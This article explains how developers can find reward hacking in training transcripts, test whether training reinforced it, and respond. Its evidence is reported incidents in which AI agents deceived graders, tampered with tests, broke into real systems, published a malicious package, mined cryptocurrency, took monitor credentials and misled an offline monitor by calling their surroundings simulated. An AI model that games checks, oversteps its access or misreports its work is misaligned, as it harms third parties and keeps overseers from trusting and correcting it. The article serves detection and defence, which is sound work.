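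A search of this size also can't examine each transcript in depth. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they spent about $400,000 in API credits on an investigation that covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board. That is about $300 per transcript, including their experiments. At the same rate, 9.2 million transcripts would cost nearly $3 billion. It makes sense to read the flagged transcripts briefly and investigate only those that seem serious in detail.

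### What reasoning text adds

The chain of thought can show why an agent took an action that looks routine, such as whether it edited a log to fix a formatting error or to hide a shortcut. OpenAI found agents trying to make it appear to a grader that they had obtained a flag honestly, for example by printing deceptive output or putting malicious code into the evaluator's container. The agents were highly explicit about these attempts in their reasoning. The chain of thought can also reveal plans that failed and left no trace in the final result.

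OpenAI had long monitored chains of thought, but mainly in models its staff used for coding rather than in research runs. When it reviewed the training behind the July incident, it searched reasoning, actions and final outputs together.

A model's reasoning helps reviewers only if the model writes down what matters. EleutherAI's early exploits often came with no word such as "cheat", and some of the models in the Meta and Duke experiment stopped acknowledging their hacks when the prompt forbade hacking. Training on a model's chain of thought may also teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but in spring 2026 it discovered that a fraction of its runs had included it by accident. A reviewer should therefore check whether the reward in a run depended on the reasoning before trusting that reasoning.

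### How Mythos 5 misled the monitor

One of the three July incidents shows that even plentiful reasoning can mislead a reader. Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. According to a document it found, an employee would install a Python package that did not yet exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The run lasted 1,881 actions, and for most of it the model's reasoning described the internet as simulated.

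Anthropic later gave the transcript to an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 with a written prompt, followed by a second filter. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The monitor had treated the actions as permitted because the model claimed that its surroundings were simulated. When given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, without the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

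If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary actions, a harmless run of 1,881 actions will collect about 19 flags. Flags on 1 per cent of a run's actions may therefore be indistinguishable from false alarms. A reviewer can't treat every flag as a sign of an exploit and has to look at the flags' rate or severity.

Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. In another of the July incidents, an internal Anthropic research model broke into a company's systems and eventually realised that the company was real. The monitor flagged this incident, but probably only because the model mentioned the harm in its reasoning. It did not flag the tool calls or their results. In the third incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, the monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack.

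The safest approach is to read each suspicious transcript both with and without its reasoning, and to keep it if either reading flags it. This would have caught all three incidents, but it takes more work and produces more false flags. If each reading wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, and the two seldom flagged the same ones, there would be nearly twice as many false flags as with one reading.

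A reader can also judge each piece of evidence separately. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from its run, without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent to be real, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. For the internal research model, the figures were 66 and 31 per cent over the period when it was debating whether the system was real. Both models could recognise much of the evidence but discounted it in context. Before using this method as a detector, a reviewer would also have to test how often it calls genuine simulations real.

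People can be persuaded in the same way. In July, Anthropic said Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

### What people should check

Reviewers can't carefully read all 95,000 flagged transcripts, but they can estimate precision from a random sample. If they read 500 of the flags in the illustration above and confirm 19, the true precision is probably between about 2 and 6 per cent, which would mean roughly 2,000 to 6,000 real cases among all the flags. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose the transcripts that look most interesting will overestimate precision.

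Anthropic designed its classifiers and read through flagged outputs, but it could not check every result by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single classifier. A classifier that misses a third of cases still gives a fair comparison between two groups if it misses the same share in both, which it won't do if the model in one group explains itself differently.

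Human judgements need checking as well. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real flaws in training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in training too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. At a precision of 4 per cent, reviewers reject 24 flags for every one they accept, and they may start rejecting them by habit. A second reviewer checking a sample of the rejected flags would reveal whether this was happening.

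How well reviewers know the agents' work also matters. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" on the message board meant a stage of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent, usually the one organising hundreds of others. A reviewer who read only a single message could easily have made the same mistake.

A transcript also shows only one of the ways a run could have gone. In July, Anthropic noted that its internal research model had stopped an attack without being told to, once it had identified the target as real. When the company later reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. Reviewers who rate a model's behaviour from one transcript should therefore be cautious about both good and bad outcomes, and rerun the important cases if they still have the model.

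### Sampling what nothing flagged

Checking the flagged transcripts cannot reveal what the filter missed. For that, people have to read a random sample of the rest. Anthropic's first stage left about 471.8 million transcripts unflagged. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and find no exploits. If a fraction p of the unflagged transcripts contained one, the chance of a clean sample would be

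(1 − p)^3,000

The chance of finding no exploits falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the unflagged transcripts contain an exploit. But 0.1 per cent of 471.8 million is about 472,000 transcripts, more than a hundred times the 4,000 real cases assumed among the flagged ones. To lower the limit to 4,000, they would have to read about 354,000 transcripts and find no exploits.

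The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every exploit in the sample. If they recognised 90 per cent of them, the limit would rise to about 524,000.

A random sample can easily miss a real pattern. Anthropic reported that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. A random sample of 3,000 episodes would have a 47 per cent chance of containing no examples. The behaviour was concentrated in tasks where the model operated websites and applications through a graphical interface. In some of these tasks, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried workarounds such as guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other people's accounts.

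Early in training, the rate within the affected group of tasks was 0.65 per cent, so a sample of 3,000 episodes from that group would contain about 20 examples. Reviewers should therefore sample each kind of task separately and read more from those with missing tools, broken graders or no known solution. They can then estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its number of episodes, much as Anthropic did after grading samples from families of tasks.

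### Searching again

Reviewers usually learn from the first round of findings what they should have searched for. OpenAI says that it improved its recall for the types of behaviour in the Hugging Face incident "with the benefit of hindsight". After seeing agents use the package server to reach the internet, it looked for other cases of agents using tools they weren't meant to use. In one case, the agent used its browser's root privileges to change the time on a social media post. That task didn't involve package servers, so a search for the server's name would not have found it.

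Agents may also develop vocabulary that nobody would think to search for. Wijk and colleagues explain that the agents in July called a scorer "causal" if it checked how they had obtained the flag, and called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag. Searching for "cheat" or "exploit" would miss many of these messages. Once reviewers have learned the terms, they can search older runs for them and may find the behaviour at an earlier stage.

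OpenAI gives no figure for the improvement in recall, which would be hard to calculate without knowing how many cases exist in total. A revised search will do well on the cases used to revise it. To test it more fairly, reviewers can set aside half of the known cases, revise the search using only the other half, and see how many of the reserved cases it finds. They would still learn little about how well it finds exploits unlike the known ones.

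Reviewers can roughly estimate how many exploits remain unfound by comparing two searches that work in different ways. Suppose a search of tool calls finds 60 real exploits and a model reading the reasoning finds 80, with 40 in both sets. The model found 40 of the 60 exploits from the other search, which suggests it finds about two-thirds of all exploits. Its 80 would then be two-thirds of a total of about 120. Together the searches found 100, so about 20 remain. This estimate works only if the searches miss cases independently. If both tend to miss the subtlest exploits, the true total is higher.

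OpenAI and Anthropic also searched different archives. OpenAI concentrated on the training runs behind models that had already misbehaved, and found exploits that had earned reward. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came from a much wider range of work, but Anthropic filtered them for one kind of event. A developer that suspects that its graders reward exploits would do better to search as wide a range of work as Anthropic did, using OpenAI's wider definition of the behaviour.

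### Starting from a security alarm

Sometimes a security system provides the first clue, as *Let It Flow* reports from the training of ROME. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

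The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Agents in training use tools most of the time, so the timing alone was modest evidence. The team confirmed the cause in the model's logs, which contained the tool calls and code that had led to the traffic. In one case the agent had opened a connection from the cloud server to an outside machine, which could allow remote access back into the server. In others it had used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

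After tracing the alarms to the agent, the team pooled the logs from its entire dataset and sorted the problems it found into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. The team gives no counts and doesn't say whether the episodes earned reward. The prompts contained no instructions to tunnel or mine, and the tasks required neither. If the agent also completed its task, the reward for doing so could still have reinforced both behaviours.

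OpenAI's alarms took much longer to reveal what its agents were doing. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a systematic check for network services, inside the research environment. OpenAI's responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then, agents had been leaving notes on package servers for more than six weeks. A search of earlier runs and server files could have shown that the problem began long before the alarm.

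Reviewers should therefore search more widely after an alarm. They can find the rollout that triggered it, read the steps leading up to the alarm, and look for the same steps in other attempts at the task and in earlier runs on the same infrastructure. They can then use what they learn to search the rest of the archive.

Security alarms are most useful for exploits that involve a network or a protected machine. An agent that copies an answer from a file it has permission to read will rarely trigger one. Even when an alarm goes off, the developer may never hear of it. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic learned about the incident only when it searched its own transcripts.

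## Showing that training rewarded the exploit and made it more frequent

A flagged transcript shows only that an agent used an exploit once. Before blaming the training, reviewers have to find out whether the exploit earned reward, whether it became more common as training went on, and whether the reward caused the increase. Besides the transcript, they need the grader's records, tests of several checkpoints and, ideally, a second training run without the exploit.

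### Did the exploit earn reward?

Reviewers can start by matching each flagged transcript to its rollout's reward. They also need the rewards of the other rollouts in its group, because a method such as GRPO reinforces a rollout only if its reward is above the group's average.

| What the joined records show | Effect of the update on the exploit |
|---|---|
| The exploit passed and some other rollouts failed | More likely |
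| The exploit passed and so did every other rollout | None |
| The exploit failed and some other rollouts passed | Less likely |
| Every rollout in the group failed | None |

Every step of a rollout shares credit for the reward, so if an agent tries to rewrite the tests, fails, and then solves the task honestly, training also reinforces the failed attempt. To find out whether an exploit caused a pass, reviewers can undo the exploit in the saved submission and rerun the grader.

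The average reward with and without the exploit matters more than any single case. Suppose agents made 10,000 attempts at tasks with a certain flaw. They exploited it in 50 attempts and passed 45 of those, and they passed 995 of the other 9,950. Attempts that used the exploit were therefore rewarded 90 per cent of the time, and the rest 10 per cent. The gap is the same as in the invented example where an exploit that began at one in a thousand overtook honest work in 18 updates. If the gap were near zero, reward would be an unlikely cause of any increase in the exploit's use.

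### What ordinary records leave out

Public test data usually does not link exploits to rewards. For *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) selected 456 trajectories, or records of complete runs, from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each trajectory and found reward hacking in 314 of them (69 per cent), with 419 separate exploit episodes. The benchmarks' own records linked almost none of the attempts to a reward. The collection includes exploits that people had deliberately elicited, so the 69 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

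Without the grader's record, a failed exploit can look like a success. In one task, an agent had to plan city districts for the strategy game Civilization VI, but it had no permission to write to the folder where the grader would look for the answer. It found that the software managing its sandbox accepted commands without a password, and it used that software to put its answer in the folder. It then read the file back to confirm the write had worked. But the grader's validity check rejected the file, and the reward was 0.

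A transcript can also look harmless because the exploit runs only after the agent has finished. Another agent had to write a program that computes movements for a simulated two-legged robot. When the grader ran the program, the program first changed the robot's description so that the robot weighed almost nothing, and almost any movement would then pass the physics checks. The transcript contains only what look like ordinary edits to a file the agent was supposed to write. However, one of those edits revealed the exploit, because it fixed the tampering code so that the code would find the robot's description during grading. Reviewers therefore need the submitted files and a log of what happened while the grader ran them.

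The evidence for a single exploit can be spread over much of a run. The median first attempt came 60 per cent of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. The agent had usually done legitimate work beforehand. Many exploits combined several weaknesses. Typically, the agent first gained control of something the grader relied on, and the grader then either took the score from it or treated a failure as a pass.

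Zheng and colleagues address this by recording how the reward is produced while the agent works. Their software logs which protected files the agent could see or change, what it submitted, what the grader read, and where the final score came from. It then returns one of four verdicts: the run was clean, the task had a weakness that the agent did not use, the agent used or attempted a forbidden route, or the evidence is insufficient.

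The test of the software covered 144 runs, 60 of which repeated known exploits. The software gave a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of them, or 96 per cent. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as failures would lower its accuracy to 84 per cent. It never classified an exploit run as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents for a violation.

For comparison, a language model given only the task, the transcript and the final result was right 36 per cent of the time, missed 65 per cent of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest runs. Guessing would have done better on a balanced sample, so the model was probably misinterpreting the transcripts as well as lacking information. This test used a different sample of runs and allowed no abstentions, so the gap between 36 and 96 per cent does not measure exactly what the extra records contribute.

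This system counts failed attempts as violations, so reviewers still have to look up the reward separately. The software can also reassess an archived run only if the evidence was recorded at the time. For older runs, reviewers may have to rerun the task from the same checkpoint with better logging, though the agent may behave differently.

### Planting exploits that a program can recognise

Another approach is to build the exploit into the test, so that nobody has to interpret a transcript. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle. They placed a layer of software between the agent and the game, which gives the agent a mock file system as well as the game's usual moves. For each planted exploit, the designers write a function

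h(observation, action) → {0,1}

which returns 1 exactly when the action triggers the exploit. The game's own reward function stays the same. Since every action passes through the added layer, the test can record the exploit and the reward together.

The games contained four kinds of planted exploit. Some games had a hidden file with the solution, and others had a bug in the source code that the agent could read. In two-player games, the agent could find its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Across 12 models, agents exploited the source-code bugs in 34.8 per cent of trajectories but tampered with an opponent's input in only 3.8 per cent.

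A model's rate for one exploit poorly predicted its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but used a planted bug in 28 per cent of trajectories. That appears to be seven trajectories out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 14 and 48 per cent.

The function detects exactly what the agent did, but it cannot determine why. An agent that opens every file to be thorough triggers it, just as one looking for the answer does. The method also cannot measure exploits that the designers did not plant.

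Impossible tasks also make exploits easy to identify, because any pass counts as one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by hacking or by writing code for the particular tests. But such tasks show only how a model behaves when it cannot succeed honestly, which may be much worse than its usual behaviour.

Reviewers can run either kind of test on every checkpoint, as long as they do not train on the results. Training on the rewards from a planted exploit would teach the agent the behaviour that the test is meant to measure.

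### Did the exploit become more common?

A rising exploit rate in the training logs may only mean that the tasks changed. Suppose agents exploit 5 per cent of broken tasks and 0.1 per cent of working ones, and these rates never change. If 10 per cent of tasks are broken, the overall rate is

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.59%

If the share of broken tasks then grows to 30 per cent, the overall rate becomes

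0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 1.57%

The rate has nearly tripled, although the model has learned nothing.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide that the model has learned to exploit them. Suppose the share of broken tasks falls from 30 to 10 per cent, while the exploit rate rises from 5 to 12 per cent on broken tasks and stays at 0.1 per cent on the others. The overall exploit rate falls from 1.57 to 1.29 per cent, even though the model has become more than twice as likely to exploit a broken task.

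Reviewers can correct for this by calculating the rate separately for each type of task and combining the results with fixed weights:

adjusted rate at checkpoint t = Σ wₖ · rₖ(t)

Here rₖ(t) is the exploit rate on tasks of type k at checkpoint t, and wₖ is the weight given to that type, which is the same at every checkpoint. With a weight of 10 per cent for broken tasks, the adjusted exploit rate stays at 0.59 per cent in the first example and rises from 0.59 to 1.29 per cent in the second. This adjustment would make OpenAI's rising curve for out-of-bounds probing much more informative.

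Separating broken tasks from working ones may not be enough to show that training caused the increase, because a run that moves on to harder problems could show more exploits even if every task works. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three games over five levels, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most of the models hacked more as the games became harder. It is safer to set aside a fixed group of tasks before training and test every checkpoint on it than to adjust for differences between tasks afterwards, since those differences may not have been recorded.

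*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, an experiment on exploits spreading between coding agents, shows how to check whether training rewarded an exploit and made it more frequent. The researchers saved the model every 25 steps during 500-step training runs and tested each saved version on 163 problems kept out of training. They also plotted exploits in the training logs. The logs show what the trainer could have reinforced, and the tests show how the model had changed.

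A set of 163 problems is large enough to track an exploit that becomes dominant, but too small to track a rare one. If 1 per cent of attempts used the exploit, one attempt per problem would produce fewer than two exploits per checkpoint on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent, reviewers would need about 4,700 independent rollouts at each of two checkpoints. Repeated attempts at the same problem tend to be similar, so in practice they would need more.

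Reviewers also have to use the same detector throughout, so if they improve it halfway through, they have to rerun it on the earlier transcripts. Even with an unchanged detector, the measured rate can rise misleadingly. If the detector caught 40 per cent of exploits early in training and 80 per cent later, once the model had begun to describe them openly, the measured rate would double even if the true rate stayed the same. Reviewers can check for this by adding known exploits, written in the style of each period, and counting how many the detector finds.

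### Did the reward cause the increase?

Testing checkpoints on the same tasks can narrow down when a habit appeared. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, Qwen3-8B hacked about 3 per cent of a separate set of coding problems after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, so most of its hacking appeared during reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also changes a model's skill and persistence, so the comparison is not enough to show that rewarding exploits caused the increase.

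To find out whether rewarding an exploit made it more frequent, developers have to repeat the training without the rewarded exploits. They can save money by starting from a checkpoint just before the first one. One copy of the model continues with the loophole open and another with it closed, on the same tasks in the same order. Both copies then take the same tests, including some with other loopholes, which show whether the model learned one trick or a wider tendency to look for weaknesses. The Qwen3-4B experiment with replaceable tests is convincing because the exploit rate stayed near zero in models trained without the loophole.

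What the comparison shows depends on how developers change the second copy's training. If they close the loophole, they remove both the exploit and its reward. If they leave it open but grade the exploit as a failure, they train the model against it, so the difference between the copies includes the effect of the penalty. Leaving exploit rollouts out of the update comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward, although the model then can't learn from any useful work in those rollouts.

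The loophole also has to be closed completely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of training a model, describes a "hack agent" that searched the training environments for leaks and weaknesses. It found many routes that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up had missed. The developers repaired the environments and reran the agent until it found no more. Some exploits may still have remained, but without such a search the supposedly clean copy might learn a different exploit.

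Training runs with identical settings can also differ by chance. If developers train each version once, the version with the loophole will score higher half the time even if the loophole has no effect. With three runs of each, chance alone would put all three loophole runs above all three clean ones only one time in 20. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, which tests models before and after training that rewards hacking, therefore plots each repeated run as well as the average.

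Repeating a training run even once may cost too much for the largest models. A short run from a saved checkpoint, or a full run with a smaller model, would still be better evidence than a rising exploit rate alone, though neither would show exactly what happened in the original run.

### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic went through much of this process after its cybersecurity incidents and did not find a single cause. It concentrated on biased reasoning, and its classifier flagged these shares of training episodes at three stages of reinforcement learning:

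| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

No model ended with a clearly higher rate than it started with, which supports Anthropic's view that its environments did not reward the trait directly. This is reasonable evidence against a strong reward across many tasks, because such a reward should have made the behaviour spread.

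The steady overall rate is weaker evidence against the possibility that training rewarded biased reasoning in only some tasks. If biased reasoning doubled from 3 to 6 per cent in a tenth of the tasks and fell from 3 to about 2.7 per cent in the rest, the overall rate would stay at 3 per cent. Anthropic does not report whether flagged episodes earned more reward than other attempts at the same tasks, which would be a more direct test. It warns that changes in its training data make the models hard to compare.

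One narrower behaviour, in which Mythos 5 acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused the act as simulated, did become less frequent. It fell from 0.65 per cent of the affected computer-use tasks early in training to 0.14 per cent late in training. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of these tasks, but does not say when. If it changed some of them during the run, the rate could have fallen even if the model had not learned to avoid this behaviour.

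Rates in the training logs also poorly predicted how models behaved in tests. Anthropic ran models through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and scored their biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average score for Claude Opus 5 fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late, while its rate in the logs hardly changed. The logs contained mostly mild cases, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely these relate to the severe reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident.

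A training comparison provides more informative evidence. Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, which had an average score of about 5.2, and trained a copy of it on more alignment environments. These are tasks that reward appropriate conduct, such as admitting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. The copy's average fell to about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

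Since the score fell in both versions, whatever caused the problem was probably already at work by the middle of the run. The comparison also suggests that extra training can reduce biased reasoning, but because it tests a remedy, it provides little evidence about the original cause. Anthropic describes only one copy, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic now thinks that leaving a few early alignment environments out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that made the model worse. It had trained one version with the environments and another without them, and the second was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it after tests showed only a small decline in alignment, within the normal variation between runs. Because the versions differed in more than one way, comparing their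 results isn't enough to determine how much the missing environments mattered.

An Anthropic experiment provides firmer evidence that training on exploits can lead to attacks on infrastructure. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The variant attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did. Anthropic had made the necessary exploits easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The result shows that this kind of training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in any of the real incidents.

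METR is investigating the Anthropic incidents independently, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. Its report of November 2026 on how quickly Anthropic develops models is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Replaying an edited transcript

Reviewers can also test what triggered a particular action. Anthropic's method, called resampling, has four steps:

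1. Cut the transcript just before the action.
2. Change one thing in it, such as a tool output or an instruction.
3. Let the model continue many times from that point.
4. Compare how often it takes the action with and without the change.

For continuations longer than one turn, another Claude model simulates the tool outputs. The method shows what the action depends on, even if the model's own explanation of it is wrong.

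For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic sampled continuations from just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package. Making it clearer that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still went ahead in about 45 per cent of continuations, much as before, so saying that the target might be real had little influence on what it did. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of continuations.

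Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came last, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays. When one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, it stopped in 55 per cent, with two turns in 45 per cent, and with three turns in 40 per cent. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues partly because it has already begun. But the reminder might also have less effect because it is further back in the text. Putting harmless, unrelated turns after the reminder would help to separate the two explanations.

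Claude Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission instead. It already recognised that it was attacking a real company, and adding a record of the company's long history made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of continuations in which it acted against the company from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut the share to zero. The model seems to have acted because it assumed it had permission, and a fix aimed only at recognising real systems would not have addressed that.

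When Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that its target was real, the model backed off in 100 per cent of replays, up from 5.5 per cent. With a neutral opening, it backed off in 14 per cent, so writing part of the model's reasoning may have had some effect regardless of what the text said. A neutral edit is a useful control because it helps measure that effect.

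These experiments identify what triggers the exploit within a run, but not the training that made the model sensitive to those triggers. To test the effect of training, reviewers could replay the same edited transcript with successive checkpoints. If later checkpoints are more likely to continue the exploit, training probably strengthened the tendency.

Anthropic ran a similar replay with different finished models, using a transcript in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. From the point where it had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of samples, compared with about 85 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 100 per cent for Opus 5. Part of this gap may come from the choice of transcript. Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the internal research model's transcript, so one replay is not enough to rank models.

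Anthropic acknowledges that its edits and invented tool outputs cannot reproduce the original environment perfectly. The earlier part of the transcript also stays in place, so a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing harmful work already there.

### Asking the model what it was doing

A simpler method is to stop the transcript and ask the model a question. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15 per cent, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

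Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 per cent of the tool outputs real, while the original clearly recognised 1 per cent as real during the incident. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original, which took no position in 27 per cent of its actions. But the original described the outputs as simulated in another 72 per cent, and often said the same when questioned, so the missing question cannot explain the whole gap.

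The wording and setting of a question also affect the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and 27 per cent when told that its reply was a private note. Opus 4.7 claimed in 75 per cent of answers that it had permission to attack the company. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none. Those questions may have made it reconsider, so the admission does not show what it believed during the attack.

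Anthropic trusts a model's reasoning and its answers more than resampling, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. But the answers are little help in determining whether training rewarded an exploit, because the model has no record of its rewards.

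## What to change once a rewarded exploit is found

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May 2026, according to OpenAI, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and found unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, responders repaired the package server that agents had taken over. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

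The team in May saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, and the responders in July dealt with a compromised server, so each group had only part of the evidence. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that the message board mattered. If they had known that agents had been coordinating for weeks, they would have had reason to ask why the agents behaved this way, as well as how to secure the server.

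### Who has to know, and who can stop a run

A rewarded exploit is both a security problem and a training problem, so several groups need to hear about it:

- the people who maintain the task and its grader, who can repair them
- the team training the model, who can keep the exploit out of further updates
- security staff, who can look for stolen credentials and other affected systems
- the owners of other runs that use the same tasks or servers

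Someone outside the team that owns the run should also have the authority to stop it, because that team loses time and computing power by stopping.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. It is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it if the alert had counted as severe enough.

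OpenAI also plans three severity thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, which will determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run, or corrects it before the next run. It gives no rates or examples for these thresholds. On the five-level severity scale, misuse of shared infrastructure and break-ins would clearly call for immediate containment. Correcting an agent that copies a fix from a project's version history could usually wait, unless the copying earns reward and is spreading quickly.

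Companies may have no legal duty to tell outsiders about incidents involving unreleased models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish the agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

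### Monitoring that can interrupt a run

OpenAI now monitors every training run and test that uses tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the incident, its monitoring did not cover all training runs and tests that used tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool calls. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

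OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what the attack looked like. The May sightings came much earlier than this alert would have, so another warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. Agents can do a lot in an hour, as the rapid growth of the July message board showed.

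Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks a tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person if a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. In its later assessment, Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviours in its own incidents. Those cases were already known, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a new kind of exploit.

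If every rollout that a classifier interrupts during training gets a reward of 0, the interruption acts as a penalty, and the model may learn what the classifier doesn't detect. Anthropic modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid encouraging this.

The agents must also have no access to the monitor. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

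### Closing the flaw

Once the run has stopped, developers can fix the flaw and remove any files, accounts and credentials that agents left behind. This stops the exploit from earning more reward, but the model may still have the habit.

After the flaw is closed, further training can weaken the habit if the model still tries the exploit on tasks where some honest attempts succeed. Suppose four of 16 rollouts solve a task honestly and another tries the exploit and fails. Under GRPO, the failed exploit gets an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes it less likely. If every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero and the update does not discourage the exploit. Closing a flaw in an impossible task therefore does little to remove the habit.

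Developers should also look for similar flaws elsewhere. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation, and it is restricting or replacing the services those machines share. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their environments or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This last test covers the kind of flaw OpenAI left open when it rebuilt the package server in July.

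### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If developers know when a habit appeared, they can discard the training that produced it. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these behaviours.

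A rollback removes the affected updates, whereas other remedies try to counteract them. It works only if developers notice the problem soon and have a checkpoint from before it began. If they resume training from that checkpoint without changing the environments, the habit will probably return. As the disclaimers show, a model can also exploit a reward that was added to improve its behaviour.

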